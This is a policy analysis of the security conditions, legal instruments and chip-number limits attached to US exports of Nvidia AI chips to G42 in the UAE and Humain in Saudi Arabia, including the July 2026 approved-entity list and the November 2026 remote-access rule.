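# Conditions on AI Chip Exports to Saudi Arabia and the UAE: Security Terms, Delivery Timelines and Compliance Checks

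## The Gulf chip deals and the risks that conditions address

In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of tens of thousands of advanced AI chips to two state-backed companies in the Persian Gulf. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain is Saudi Arabia's national AI company. The US government attached security conditions to the sales but has not published them. Such conditions are meant to allow the sales while keeping the chips, and the AI models that run on them, away from parties the United States wants to exclude, chiefly in China.

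### Chips, data centres and licences

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Chavez (2025) explains in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that AI chips are designed for parallel computation, which means they do many calculations at once. Most of the work of training a model is computation of this kind. Nvidia, a US company, makes the chips in the Gulf deals. Analysts measure mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips with the same computing power. One Nvidia GB200 equals about 2.5 H100s, according to *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, a commentary by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The chip that the US government approved for the Gulf is the GB300, a later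 model of the same Blackwell generation. If it is at least as powerful as the GB200, 35,000 of them equal 87,500 H100s or more.

An AI data centre is a building or campus housing thousands of these chips, along with networking, cooling and power supply. Companies usually state its size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) of electricity. Power capacity gives only a rough estimate of the number of chips. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), 35,000 Blackwell chips fill a centre of about 100 MW, which works out at 350,000 per gigawatt. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, puts the figure at roughly 500,000.

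The Gulf governments want these centres because they hope AI can transform their oil-dependent economies, and they have the energy and capital to build on a large scale. Fortune (2025) reported that Humain aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which would place it behind only the United States and China. Just Security describes speculation that Gulf states also meant their investments to secure Washington's protection, even in a post-oil future.

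Washington can set terms partly because AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports, can refuse a licence for a particular export or grant one with conditions. The rules still apply after the first sale because they also cover re-export, the shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. How they apply can depend on the end user, the party that finally receives and uses the item.

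In 2025 the Gulf buyers mostly could not get AI chips elsewhere, which made the law more effective. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* cites public reporting that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make about 400,000 AI chips for Huawei that year, probably too few to meet China's own demand. The first announced deployment of Huawei AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000. These figures are more than a year old, and Chavez warned in October 2025 that China was advancing quickly enough to shorten the time left for favourable deals.

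### From the May 2025 agreements to November 2026

Just before President Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, the Commerce Department abandoned the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era framework that would have governed chip exports worldwide. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the administration no longer intends to replace it. Even without the rule, earlier regulations still required US approval for every sale of advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

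The Saudi agreements came first. On 13 May Trump announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Nvidia announced that Humain would build data centres of up to 500 MW over five years, using several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. The first delivery was to be 18,000 GB300s.

Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE presidents attended the unveiling of a 5 GW campus that G42 would build and US companies would help operate. The Commerce Department, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), called it the largest AI campus outside the United States and tied it to a new agreement between the governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE promised stringent measures against chip diversion. Media reports put planned shipments at 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the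 rest for US companies operating in the UAE.

None of this amounted to a licence. The Commerce Department approved the exports on 19 November 2025, a day after Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman agreed a memorandum on AI (Washington Technology, *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement*, 2025). The department's four-paragraph *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorises "both companies" to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The wording implies that this limit applies to each company, and Just Security also reads it that way, as enough for a 100 MW centre in each country. Approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still unsettled.

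The quantity was small compared with what the buyers wanted. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000, some of them for sites in the United States. Deliveries were also slow. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026.

Since 10 July 2026, a BIS rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), has allowed approved recipients, including G42, to receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence. Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR lists these recipients. Saudi buyers still need a licence.

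In October 2026, Humain announced a plan with Nvidia for about 27,000 more chips and up to 84 MW. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), the first phase consists of roughly 6,000 Blackwell chips, with deployment starting in the last quarter of 2026, and the second of 21,000 next-generation Vera Rubin chips in 2027. An unnamed US customer would take 50 MW of the second phase, which still awaited final agreements. Humain did not make clear whether the 84 MW counts towards its earlier targets or adds to them.

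Financing followed in November, when Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported loans from the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million pays for chips drawing about 25 MW, and up to $373 million pays for grid connections that could serve 1 GW. Humain is therefore preparing grid capacity for far more chips than it has financed.

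Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia's chief executive gave US lawmakers a new opportunity to push for chip controls. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, reported in mid-November that leading members of both parties wanted the controls in this year's defence policy act.

### Four risks

Diversion is the movement of chips to a person, place or use that the export approval does not allow. For example, a Gulf operator might order 10,000 chips, install 8,000 and sell the rest through a trading company to a buyer in Shenzhen. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, thought a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach could easily solve the problem. In remarks quoted by The National (2025), he argued that AI hardware is bulky and "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". His argument holds better for chips that inspectors can visit and count than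 for a shipment that never arrives. Chavez notes that reports of possible diversion to Chinese companies continued even after G42 had removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms.

The US has also eased its policy on direct chip sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. The change does not cover the more powerful Blackwell chips now going to the Gulf, so there is still a reason to smuggle them into China.

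Counting racks does not prevent remote access, in which a customer uses chips over a network without ever holding them. A Chinese developer that cannot buy GB300s might rent several thousand in Riyadh through a subsidiary in a third country and train its model there, while every chip stayed where the licence required. The US and Emirati governments promised in May 2025 to strengthen know-your-customer checks, the identity checks that a cloud provider runs on its clients. However, the actual limits on Chinese use were in the licence conditions, and Just Security points out that those limits lapsed in the UAE where the July rule removed the licence.

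A thief may want the AI model running on the chips more than the chips themselves. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever copies them has the model without having paid to train it. For example, if a US company served its newest model to regional customers from Abu Dhabi, an intruder or a bribed technician could copy the weights to an outside server. A cap on chip numbers offers little protection against this, because even a small installation can expose a valuable model. Chavez reports that Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, said it had considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design for that partnership to isolate both chips and weights from the rest of the building.

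Frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models of the day, can move abroad even if everyone obeys the rules, which makes it a different sort of risk. An unnamed US official said in 2025 that, under the G42 deal, the most powerful training facility of 2029 might be in the UAE rather than the United States. The host government would then have strong leverage in any dispute. It could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips, according to Just Security's 2025 analysis. US companies that can build in the Gulf will also push less hard for the permitting and energy reforms that would let them build in America, according to the same analysis.

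That outcome is probably less likely now than it was in May 2025. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had already observed that chips alone do not produce competitive frontier models and that many of the countries buying them lack talent. Iranian drones and missiles then struck data centres in Bahrain and the UAE during the war with Iran. Just Security assumes a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in construction costs outside computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. Under those fairly mild assumptions, returns on a UAE data centre are likely to fall below returns on an American one. But the war may end, and the campuses and grid connections will remain. Export conditions can do little about the missile threat except steer the chips elsewhere.

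The four risks call for different remedies. Inspections help prevent diversion, customer checks help keep out barred remote users, and cybersecurity helps protect model weights from theft. Only the decision about how many chips to sell, and to whom, directly affects whether frontier development moves offshore.

### The case for selling

The critics accept much of the case for selling. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that well-made deals could protect US technology, expand foreign markets for US companies and build partnerships with states that might otherwise lean towards China. Chips and cloud services are major American exports, and Gulf funds have capital that US AI companies want for research and data centres, as Fortune (2025) noted during Trump's tour. The two Carnegie analysts are much less impressed by headline investment pledges, which often include projects already under way.

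Supporters also expect the deals to increase American influence. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of the Abu Dhabi campus that American companies would run the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. In his Middle East Institute memo, Soliman goes further and describes a "compute marathon" with China, in which the United States keeps its lead by enlarging its total computing capacity through partners overseas. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy worry that a data centre in Abu Dhabi would instead weaken the American position.

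Much of this disagreement depends on who operates the computers. Chavez contrasts Microsoft's arrangement in the UAE, where Microsoft operates its own cloud inside G42's buildings, with the Nvidia-Humain project, where Humain is to own and operate the whole computing system. Soliman's calculation works reasonably well for the Microsoft arrangement, but applying it to the Humain project requires trusting that Saudi and American interests will stay aligned for as long as the chips last.

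Huawei had few chips to export in 2025, so the argument that China will sell if the United States does not was a weak reason to rush into very large deals. It is a stronger reason not to keep buyers waiting indefinitely, because Chinese companies can offer smaller installations with fewer conditions, and a country that builds its services on Chinese models and hardware may find it expensive to switch back.

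### Two proposals

Two sets of recommendations supply most of the material for a workable package, and they come from different authors with different aims. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy published theirs through Carnegie on 16 May 2025, during Trump's tour and six months before the approvals. They offered four indicators by which an outsider could judge a deal:

- how many chips it allows
- who the main beneficiaries are, and whether one state-backed company gets everything
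- what security measures protect the technology
- what concessions the other government makes, above all on its investments in China's AI and chip industries

The third indicator contains the fullest list of security terms in either proposal. It covers ties to China and other US adversaries, cybersecurity standards for large data centres, restrictions on remote use by Chinese customers, US permission before any re-export, and regular reports on where the chips are.

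Soliman wrote for the Middle East Institute in January 2026, after the approvals were public, and focused on predictability. He asked the Commerce Department to publish its security and reporting requirements, define the time between approval and delivery, and turn the Gulf deals into a repeatable framework that other countries could join. He listed physical security, cybersecurity and the prevention of leakage to restricted countries as subjects that public standards should cover, but left the content of those standards to the government.

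The two proposals conflict on one point. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want Washington to keep the power to curtail or end chip access when a buyer breaks the terms, and they acknowledge that foreign governments will resist this. Soliman wants buyers to know when their hardware will arrive so that they can plan gigawatt-scale sites around it. These aims conflict because committing to a delivery date weakens the threat to withhold chips, and buyers can't rely on the date if that threat is open-ended. A compliance checkpoint, which neither proposal includes, could reconcile them by making further deliveries depend on verified compliance at a scheduled review.

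## Legal instruments that make conditions binding

To enforce Gulf buyers' promises to guard their AI chips, US officials have used conditions on individual export licences, a list of approved recipients who need no licence, and agreements between governments or companies.

### Conditions on a licence

BIS can attach conditions to a licence because the export would be illegal without the licence. Suppose a US supplier applies to ship 5,000 GB300s to a data centre in Riyadh. BIS could approve the application on condition that the chips stay at that address and that the operator checks its customers' identities and reports the chips' location twice a year. The supplier must then pass these conditions on in writing to the companies they bind. Anyone who breaks them violates the EAR. For an order of this size, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows civil penalties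 of up to twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also suspend or revoke the licence, which may worry a buyer awaiting its next delivery more than a fine would.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can write different licence conditions for each buyer and site without amending any regulation. The Trump administration has used this flexibility a good deal. It dropped the AI diffusion rule, but according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026), it has since imposed many of the same security and customer-check requirements country by country or case by case. The firm's examples include the November 2025 approvals for the Gulf and the change of policy on chip sales to China. BIS published its licensing criteria for the China sales in January 2026, so conditions of this kind can be public.

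However, under section 750.7 of the EAR, licence conditions stop binding exporters and foreign recipients once the same export would need no licence. BIS can therefore release a buyer from conditions on chips already delivered, as well as on future deliveries, by lifting the licence requirement.

### How the July 2026 rule works

The EAR sort countries into groups. Group D:3 lists countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, D:4 lists those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 lists those under a US arms embargo, including China. Group A:5 lists close partners, and exporters to these countries can use the widest range of licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain controlled items without applying each time.

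On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. It cited the US-UAE military partnership, Emirati support in the confrontation with Iran, and the UAE's own export-control system. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, calls the UAE's place in A:5 odd because the country belongs to none of the four traditional multilateral export-control regimes.

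On its own, the change of group would have freed AI chips for every buyer in the UAE. Since May 2025 BIS had enforced its licence requirement for the most powerful chips only in countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, leaving out any that were also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. An Emirati company would have fallen outside all of these categories. BIS therefore kept a licence requirement for the UAE in particular and exempted the recipients named in a new approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740. The Federal Register text has three kinds of entry:

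- **UAE government agencies**, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. State-owned corporations do not qualify under this entry, and neither do the agencies' contractors or grantees.
- **G42 and Core42**, G42's cloud-computing company.
- **Eight US companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

The list covers the American companies more broadly. Any Microsoft subsidiary can receive chips in the UAE, whereas the G42 entry names only the holding company and one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. Core42 has its own entry, but other G42 affiliates cannot assume they are covered. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that backs AI projects, is not on the list. BIS stated only that it intends to review licence applications involving MGX favourably, so those shipments still need licences.

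The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the shipment) and every end user are on the list, regardless of who pays for the chips. Egan, Leiter and colleagues warn exporters in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that checking the purchaser is not enough. If G42 bought 5,000 GB300s and sent 1,000 to an unlisted company in Dubai, that transfer would need a licence even though the chips never left the country.

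A company that wants a place on the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser and has 30 days to decide, and BIS has five more days to tell the applicant. The rule sets no consequence for a missed deadline. BIS weighs US security and foreign policy interests, including the company's ability to comply and its record. The departments of Defense and Energy, which take part in the ordinary review of licence applications, have no role under the rule.

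An approval can cover AI chips, a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), or both. The rule provides for no other variation in scope, so it has no standard way to approve a company for only 20,000 chips or one secure building. BIS could still privately ask a company to commit to such limits before adding it to the list, but the commitments would not appear there, and it is unclear what would make them binding.

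### Is access really "licence-free"?

Press reports described the change in broad terms. Freifeld (2026), in the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, accurately wrote that the United States had "loosened export controls" on the UAE. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, reported that the Emirati government would be able to obtain a wide range of sensitive technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), similarly uses the term "license-free" for both chips and military items.

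Squire Patton Boggs objects that the rule widens access to licence exceptions but leaves the underlying licence requirements in place. The objection is correct for most of the goods involved. A company shipping military or satellite equipment under the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception can ship only to recipients approved for STA, and it must keep records, obtain acknowledgements from the recipient and meet the exception's other terms.

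For AI chips, the press description is more accurate. According to the law firm Covington, a listed recipient can receive them without a licence or a licence exception. STA's conditions therefore do not apply. G42 is approved for chips but not for STA, so it can import a GB300 without a licence but may need one for a controlled thermal-imaging camera. The eight American companies can receive both without a licence.

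Within the UAE, therefore, only the government and ten named companies can receive AI chips without a licence. The July rule did not ease chip exports to unlisted Emirati companies.

### G42's deadline and its planned conversion

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. (Egan and colleagues give the date as 10 April, but the regulation gives 6 April.) The American companies' approvals have no end date.

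BIS stated in the rule's explanatory preamble that the two companies will have to apply to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the 6 April deadline. Just Security reports that Emirati officials promised G42 would become a US company with mostly American owners, which would give Washington more oversight of its operations.

The regulation itself is stricter than the preamble. The note beneath G42's entry provides that the approval expires on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and it does not mention conversion. Under a literal reading, G42 would lose its place on the list in April if BIS did nothing, even if it had become a US company in March. BIS presumably means to act if the conversion goes ahead, either by extending the entry or by moving G42 to the part of the list for US companies. As the list now stands, the move would also remove the expiry date,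 and with it an occasion for reviewing G42's conduct.

BIS has not defined "U.S. company", and the possible meanings vary widely. G42 could register a parent company in Delaware within weeks and leave its Emirati owners in control. Moving its headquarters to the United States would be harder, and would match BIS's description of the eight American companies as "U.S.-headquartered". Selling a majority stake to American investors would be a much larger change, and is the only one of these options that fits the reported promise. Even then, a minority owner can keep considerable control through special voting shares or the right to appoint directors.

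If conversion under any of these definitions made G42 a company organised under US law, G42 would become a US person under the EAR. The EAR restrict the support that US persons, wherever they are, may give to certain foreign military and weapons projects. American courts could also exercise jurisdiction over the company more easily. But becoming American would not by itself oblige G42 to meet a cybersecurity standard or report where its chips are. If Washington wants those duties to continue, BIS will have to write them into the list or into a new agreement.

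As far as public reporting shows, G42 had not completed a conversion by early December 2026, four months before the deadline.

### What lapsed with the licences

According to a critical article in Just Security, the July rule lets G42 buy millions of AI chips without the security conditions that the Commerce Department had placed on earlier shipments. The article argues that Washington has lost visibility and legal authority that it could have used to protect model weights, and that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return.

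The text of the list supports most of this. G42's entry does not limit chip numbers, set a cybersecurity standard, require reporting or restrict Chinese customers. A note allows delivery to any of the company's addresses in the UAE. The validated end-user programme, a separate BIS scheme, ties advance approval of data centres to security reviews, but Supplement No. 8 has no such link. Because of section 750.7, the loss probably extends to chips that G42 had already received under licence.

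Just Security's phrase "near-unfettered access" is fair as a description of what G42 may buy, but it goes too far on what G42 may do with the chips. Its approval covers only chips going to or within the UAE, so a re-export to China would still need a licence. BIS also stated that a place on the list does not override Part 744 of the EAR, which restricts particular uses and users in every country. Several of these general rules matter for AI chips:

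- **Chinese companies abroad.** Exporters need a licence to supply AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another D:5 country or Macau, even if it operates elsewhere, as Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. G42 could not pass chips to a Chinese firm's office in Abu Dhabi without one.
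- **Weapons and military intelligence.** A licence requirement can apply when a supplier knows, or has reason to know, that chips will train AI models for Chinese parties and that the models will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Covington advises exporters to check for this before shipping.
- **Knowing involvement in a violation.** A company may not sell, move or service chips if it knows that someone has violated the rules with them or is about to. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability.

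Part 744 also contains the controls on companies that BIS has named as security threats. In September 2025 BIS extended these controls to the companies' affiliates, but it suspended the change two months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, an affiliate of a named company may escape controls that would apply to the company itself.

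These general rules protect less than licence conditions do, because most of them depend on what a supplier knows and they give BIS no routine information about what happens inside a data centre. However, some Emirati companies built security and anti-diversion systems to satisfy their earlier licences, and Morgan Lewis expects US officials to measure other companies against them. G42 also has a strong incentive to keep its systems running while its approval is up for renewal, but that incentive could weaken once the approval becomes permanent.

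### The November 2026 rule

The lapse of the limits on remote access was especially serious when Just Security published its criticism in July, because the general rules barely covered remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, recounts that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. Under that position, renting chips in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese company did not legally count as an export to that company.

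The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filled part of this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s.

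The new control is in Part 744, so being on the approved-entity list should not exempt G42. The control also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. A centre that already served such customers above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue serving them.

Just Security's objection is therefore weaker on remote access than it was in July, though the earlier conditions may have been tighter than the new rule. Those conditions remain unpublished, so only the government and the companies can compare the two. The objection still stands on cybersecurity, reporting and chip numbers.

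The November rule also makes the position of unlisted Emirati companies unclear. In the EAR, paragraph (A) governs licences for the most powerful AI chips, such as the GB300, and paragraph (B) governs licences for weaker ones. In July BIS amended paragraph (B) to name the UAE and exempt the listed recipients, but left paragraph (A) unchanged because it still contained a worldwide licence requirement from the abandoned AI diffusion rule. Covington pointed out at the time that the exemption for the most powerful chips therefore depended on the preamble and the list.

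In November BIS repealed the worldwide requirement and changed paragraph (A). Morrison Foerster describes the result as a licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. That description leaves out the UAE, which is not one of the five and has not been in D:4 since July. But BIS presents the five-country requirement as an addition to "the current license requirements", which suggests that it meant to keep the one for the UAE. Exempting every Emirati company would also be strange in a rule written to stop diversion. A supplier with an unlisted customer in Dubai should check the new wording of paragraph (A) before relying on either reading.

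The list seems to have changed little, if at all, in its first weeks. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) shows that by late August the list was in the codified regulations with the same opening terms.

### Agreements between companies and governments

A contract can remain binding after a licence requirement ends. When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, the two companies announced an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they had developed in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments. The agreement committed them to follow US and international rules on trade, security and the responsible use of AI. Its full text is not public.

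Microsoft's agreement with G42 relied on commercial enforcement. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. If G42 let a barred customer use Microsoft's technology, for example, Microsoft could bring a claim, and arbitrators in London, rather than an Emirati judge, would decide whether G42 had broken the agreement. If they awarded damages, Microsoft could ask courts in other countries to collect the money from G42's assets there, because most trading nations enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 United Nations convention.

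This gives an American company a usable remedy against a foreign partner that BIS might struggle to punish. But Microsoft has to be willing to use it, and a public dispute would hurt its investment, since it owns part of G42 and Smith took a seat on G42's board. Damages also would not bring back a stolen model or a missing server.

In 2024 the US government could counter Microsoft's mixed motives because Microsoft needed export licences for its Emirati data centres. Axios reported that December that the Commerce Department had approved chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE. The licence required Microsoft to keep out personnel from countries under US arms embargoes. If G42 had breached its contract with Microsoft and Microsoft had ignored it, Commerce could have held up Microsoft's next chip shipment.

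The July rule weakened that arrangement. Microsoft no longer needs a licence to send its own AI chips to the UAE, so Commerce has less to withhold. The loss of the licence requirement does not by itself end the assurance agreement, unless its unpublished terms provide for that. The agreement may now be the most detailed set of security promises still binding G42, but it covers G42's partnership with Microsoft, and nothing public indicates that it applies to chips G42 buys for itself.

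Agreements between governments have a different weakness, because they don't automatically bind the companies involved. In the May 2025 framework, the UAE promised strong measures against chip diversion and matching investments in American AI infrastructure. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the UAE reaffirmed the investment commitments when the agency issued the July rule. But BIS did not make either promise a condition of being on the approved-entity list. If the UAE invested less than it had pledged, that would not put G42 or its suppliers in violation of the EAR.

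Washington's response to a broken promise of this kind would be political and could be quick. Squire Patton Boggs stresses that the UAE's new status is purely administrative, so the US government can revise it at any time. BIS adopted the July rule without advance notice or public comment and could remove a company from the list in the same way. The threat of removal is real but poorly suited to small faults. If a company filed a report late, BIS would have to either ignore it or put the whole company back under licensing, unless it had first written more graduated measures into the list.

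### One shipment to three recipients

Consider a US supplier with 5,000 GB300s to sell in December 2026. Its legal duties depend heavily on the address.

| | G42, Abu Dhabi | Unlisted company, Dubai | Humain, Riyadh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the shipment | Not needed, if every end user is on the list | Needed under the July rule; check paragraph (A) since November | Needed |
| Security terms set by BIS for this buyer | None in the list | Whatever BIS writes into the licence | Whatever BIS writes into the licence |
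| General rules on Chinese and military use | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| Next change in view | Approval expires 6 April 2027 | Company may apply for a place on the list | None announced |

The supplier can ship to G42 after confirming that G42 has approval for AI chips, that no unlisted company will be an end user, and that there is no sign of a forbidden use. If the delivery slipped to May 2027 and BIS had not extended the approval, the same order would need a licence.

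The Dubai company's supplier can apply for a licence, to which BIS can attach conditions on security and customers, or the company can ask for a place on the list and expect a decision within 30 days. The list is much better for the company because it covers all later shipments and has no published security terms. The rule doesn't require BIS to grant a licence first, but BIS would learn more and keep more control if it did so and considered the company for the list after a year or two of good conduct.

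Humain needs a licence because Saudi Arabia is still in group D:4. The supplier must follow the security and reporting conditions that BIS attaches to the licence, and Humain must follow those that apply to it. Having an American customer in the data centre would not change these requirements. Amazon's place on the list lets it receive chips in the UAE without a licence but has no effect in Saudi Arabia.

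A Saudi company and an Emirati competitor that buy the same chip for the same purpose therefore face quite different rules. Just Security doubts that Washington can sustain the difference and predicted in July that Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states would seek similar treatment. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template if Washington extends such treatment to other partners, while Squire Patton Boggs says the text does not show whether BIS intends to use it elsewhere. No Saudi request had become public by early December 2026. If BIS copied the Emirati list unchanged for Saudi Arabia, Humain's licence conditions would lapse, as G42's did.

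## Limits on chip numbers and choice of recipients

Limits on chip numbers mainly address the risk that frontier AI development moves to the Gulf, because training a frontier model takes a very large cluster of chips networked to work on the same job. In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy based rough thresholds for the Gulf deals on cluster sizes at the time.

They considered tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk. A Saudi or Emirati company that amassed more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would be on track to build frontier-scale data centres. More than a million H100-equivalents by 2027 could be enough for one company to build the world's largest AI training cluster.

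Calling this "manageable" assumes that Washington mainly wants to keep frontier development at home. Tens of thousands of chips can still support nuclear weapons modelling and sophisticated intelligence analysis. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer that runs nuclear simulations, has 44,000 AMD chips. But the two analysts think a limit low enough to rule out such work would be impractical, because so many customers can rent clusters of this size remotely.

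The thresholds leave a wide gap between deals that are clearly manageable and deals that clearly put the recipient on the way to the frontier. A deal for 200,000 H100-equivalents falls in that gap, so officials would have to judge it on other grounds, such as who gets the chips.

### The deals in H100-equivalents

The table applies the Carnegie analysts' GB200 ratio of 2.5 to every deal. Applying it to the GB300, a later model, is an assumption, and the results are more likely to be too low than too high.

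| Deal or plan | Chips | H100-equivalents | Position against the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's first delivery | 18,000 | 45,000 | Manageable |
| November 2025 approval, for each company | 35,000 | 87,500 | Manageable |
| G42's planned share of UAE chips | 100,000 a year | 250,000 a year | Passes 400,000 in the second year |
| All planned UAE chips | 500,000 a year | 1,250,000 a year | Passes a million in the first year, but across several companies |
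| Humain's three-year plan | Up to 600,000 | Up to 1,500,000 | Passes a million, but some chips are for US sites |

The approved sales total 175,000 H100-equivalents for two companies in two countries, which is small compared with the plans. G42's planned share alone would pass 400,000 after about 19 months. AI chips last three to five years, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, so many of G42's first chips would still be running when its total reached a million after four years. An annual limit therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the total stock of chips.

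Officials also have to choose whether to limit the number of chips or their total computing power. The November 2025 approval limits computing power, since it covers "the equivalent of" up to 35,000 GB300s. If a Vera Rubin chip, from Nvidia's next generation, were twice as powerful as a GB300, the 21,000 that Humain plans to install in 2027 would count as 42,000 GB300s and exceed the allowance, although they would be well within a limit of 35,000 chips.

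### How the thresholds have aged

In May 2025 the largest AI data centre, built by xAI, reportedly had about 200,000 H100s. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that seven months later OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 GB200s. That is equivalent to 250,000 H100s.

The largest clusters of late 2026 are probably much bigger. xAI had planned to put up to a million GB200s, equivalent to 2.5 million H100s, on one site, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. A company that reached 400,000 H100-equivalents now would probably be behind the frontier, and a million might no longer be enough for the world's largest cluster.

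The approved sales look smaller than they did a year ago. Each buyer's 35,000 GB300s would fill a data centre of about 100 MW, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues call "large, but no longer frontier-training scale". The plan for the UAE still looks enormous because it would add about five times Abilene's December 2025 stock every year.

Whether the United States should raise the thresholds depends on which risks it wants to reduce. A limit set as a share of the largest American cluster and updated each year would make sense if the aim is to keep frontier AI development in the United States. It would do less to limit surveillance or weapons research. Better algorithms let developers get more out of the same chips, so 87,500 H100-equivalents become more useful for those purposes even as they fall further behind the frontier.

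### The caps in the AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 set caps on chip exports to most countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It left 18 close allies and partners almost unrestricted and kept the existing bans on arms-embargoed countries.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips per country for buyers without trusted status, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A company from the middle group that met strict security standards could buy 320,000 H100-equivalents over two years. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that this would leave it about twelve months,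 or one chip generation, behind the frontier by 2027.

Trusted companies from the United States and its close allies could place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-group country. They could place no more than a quarter in total outside the United States and its close allies, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). For the largest American companies, 7% would probably have exceeded 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027.

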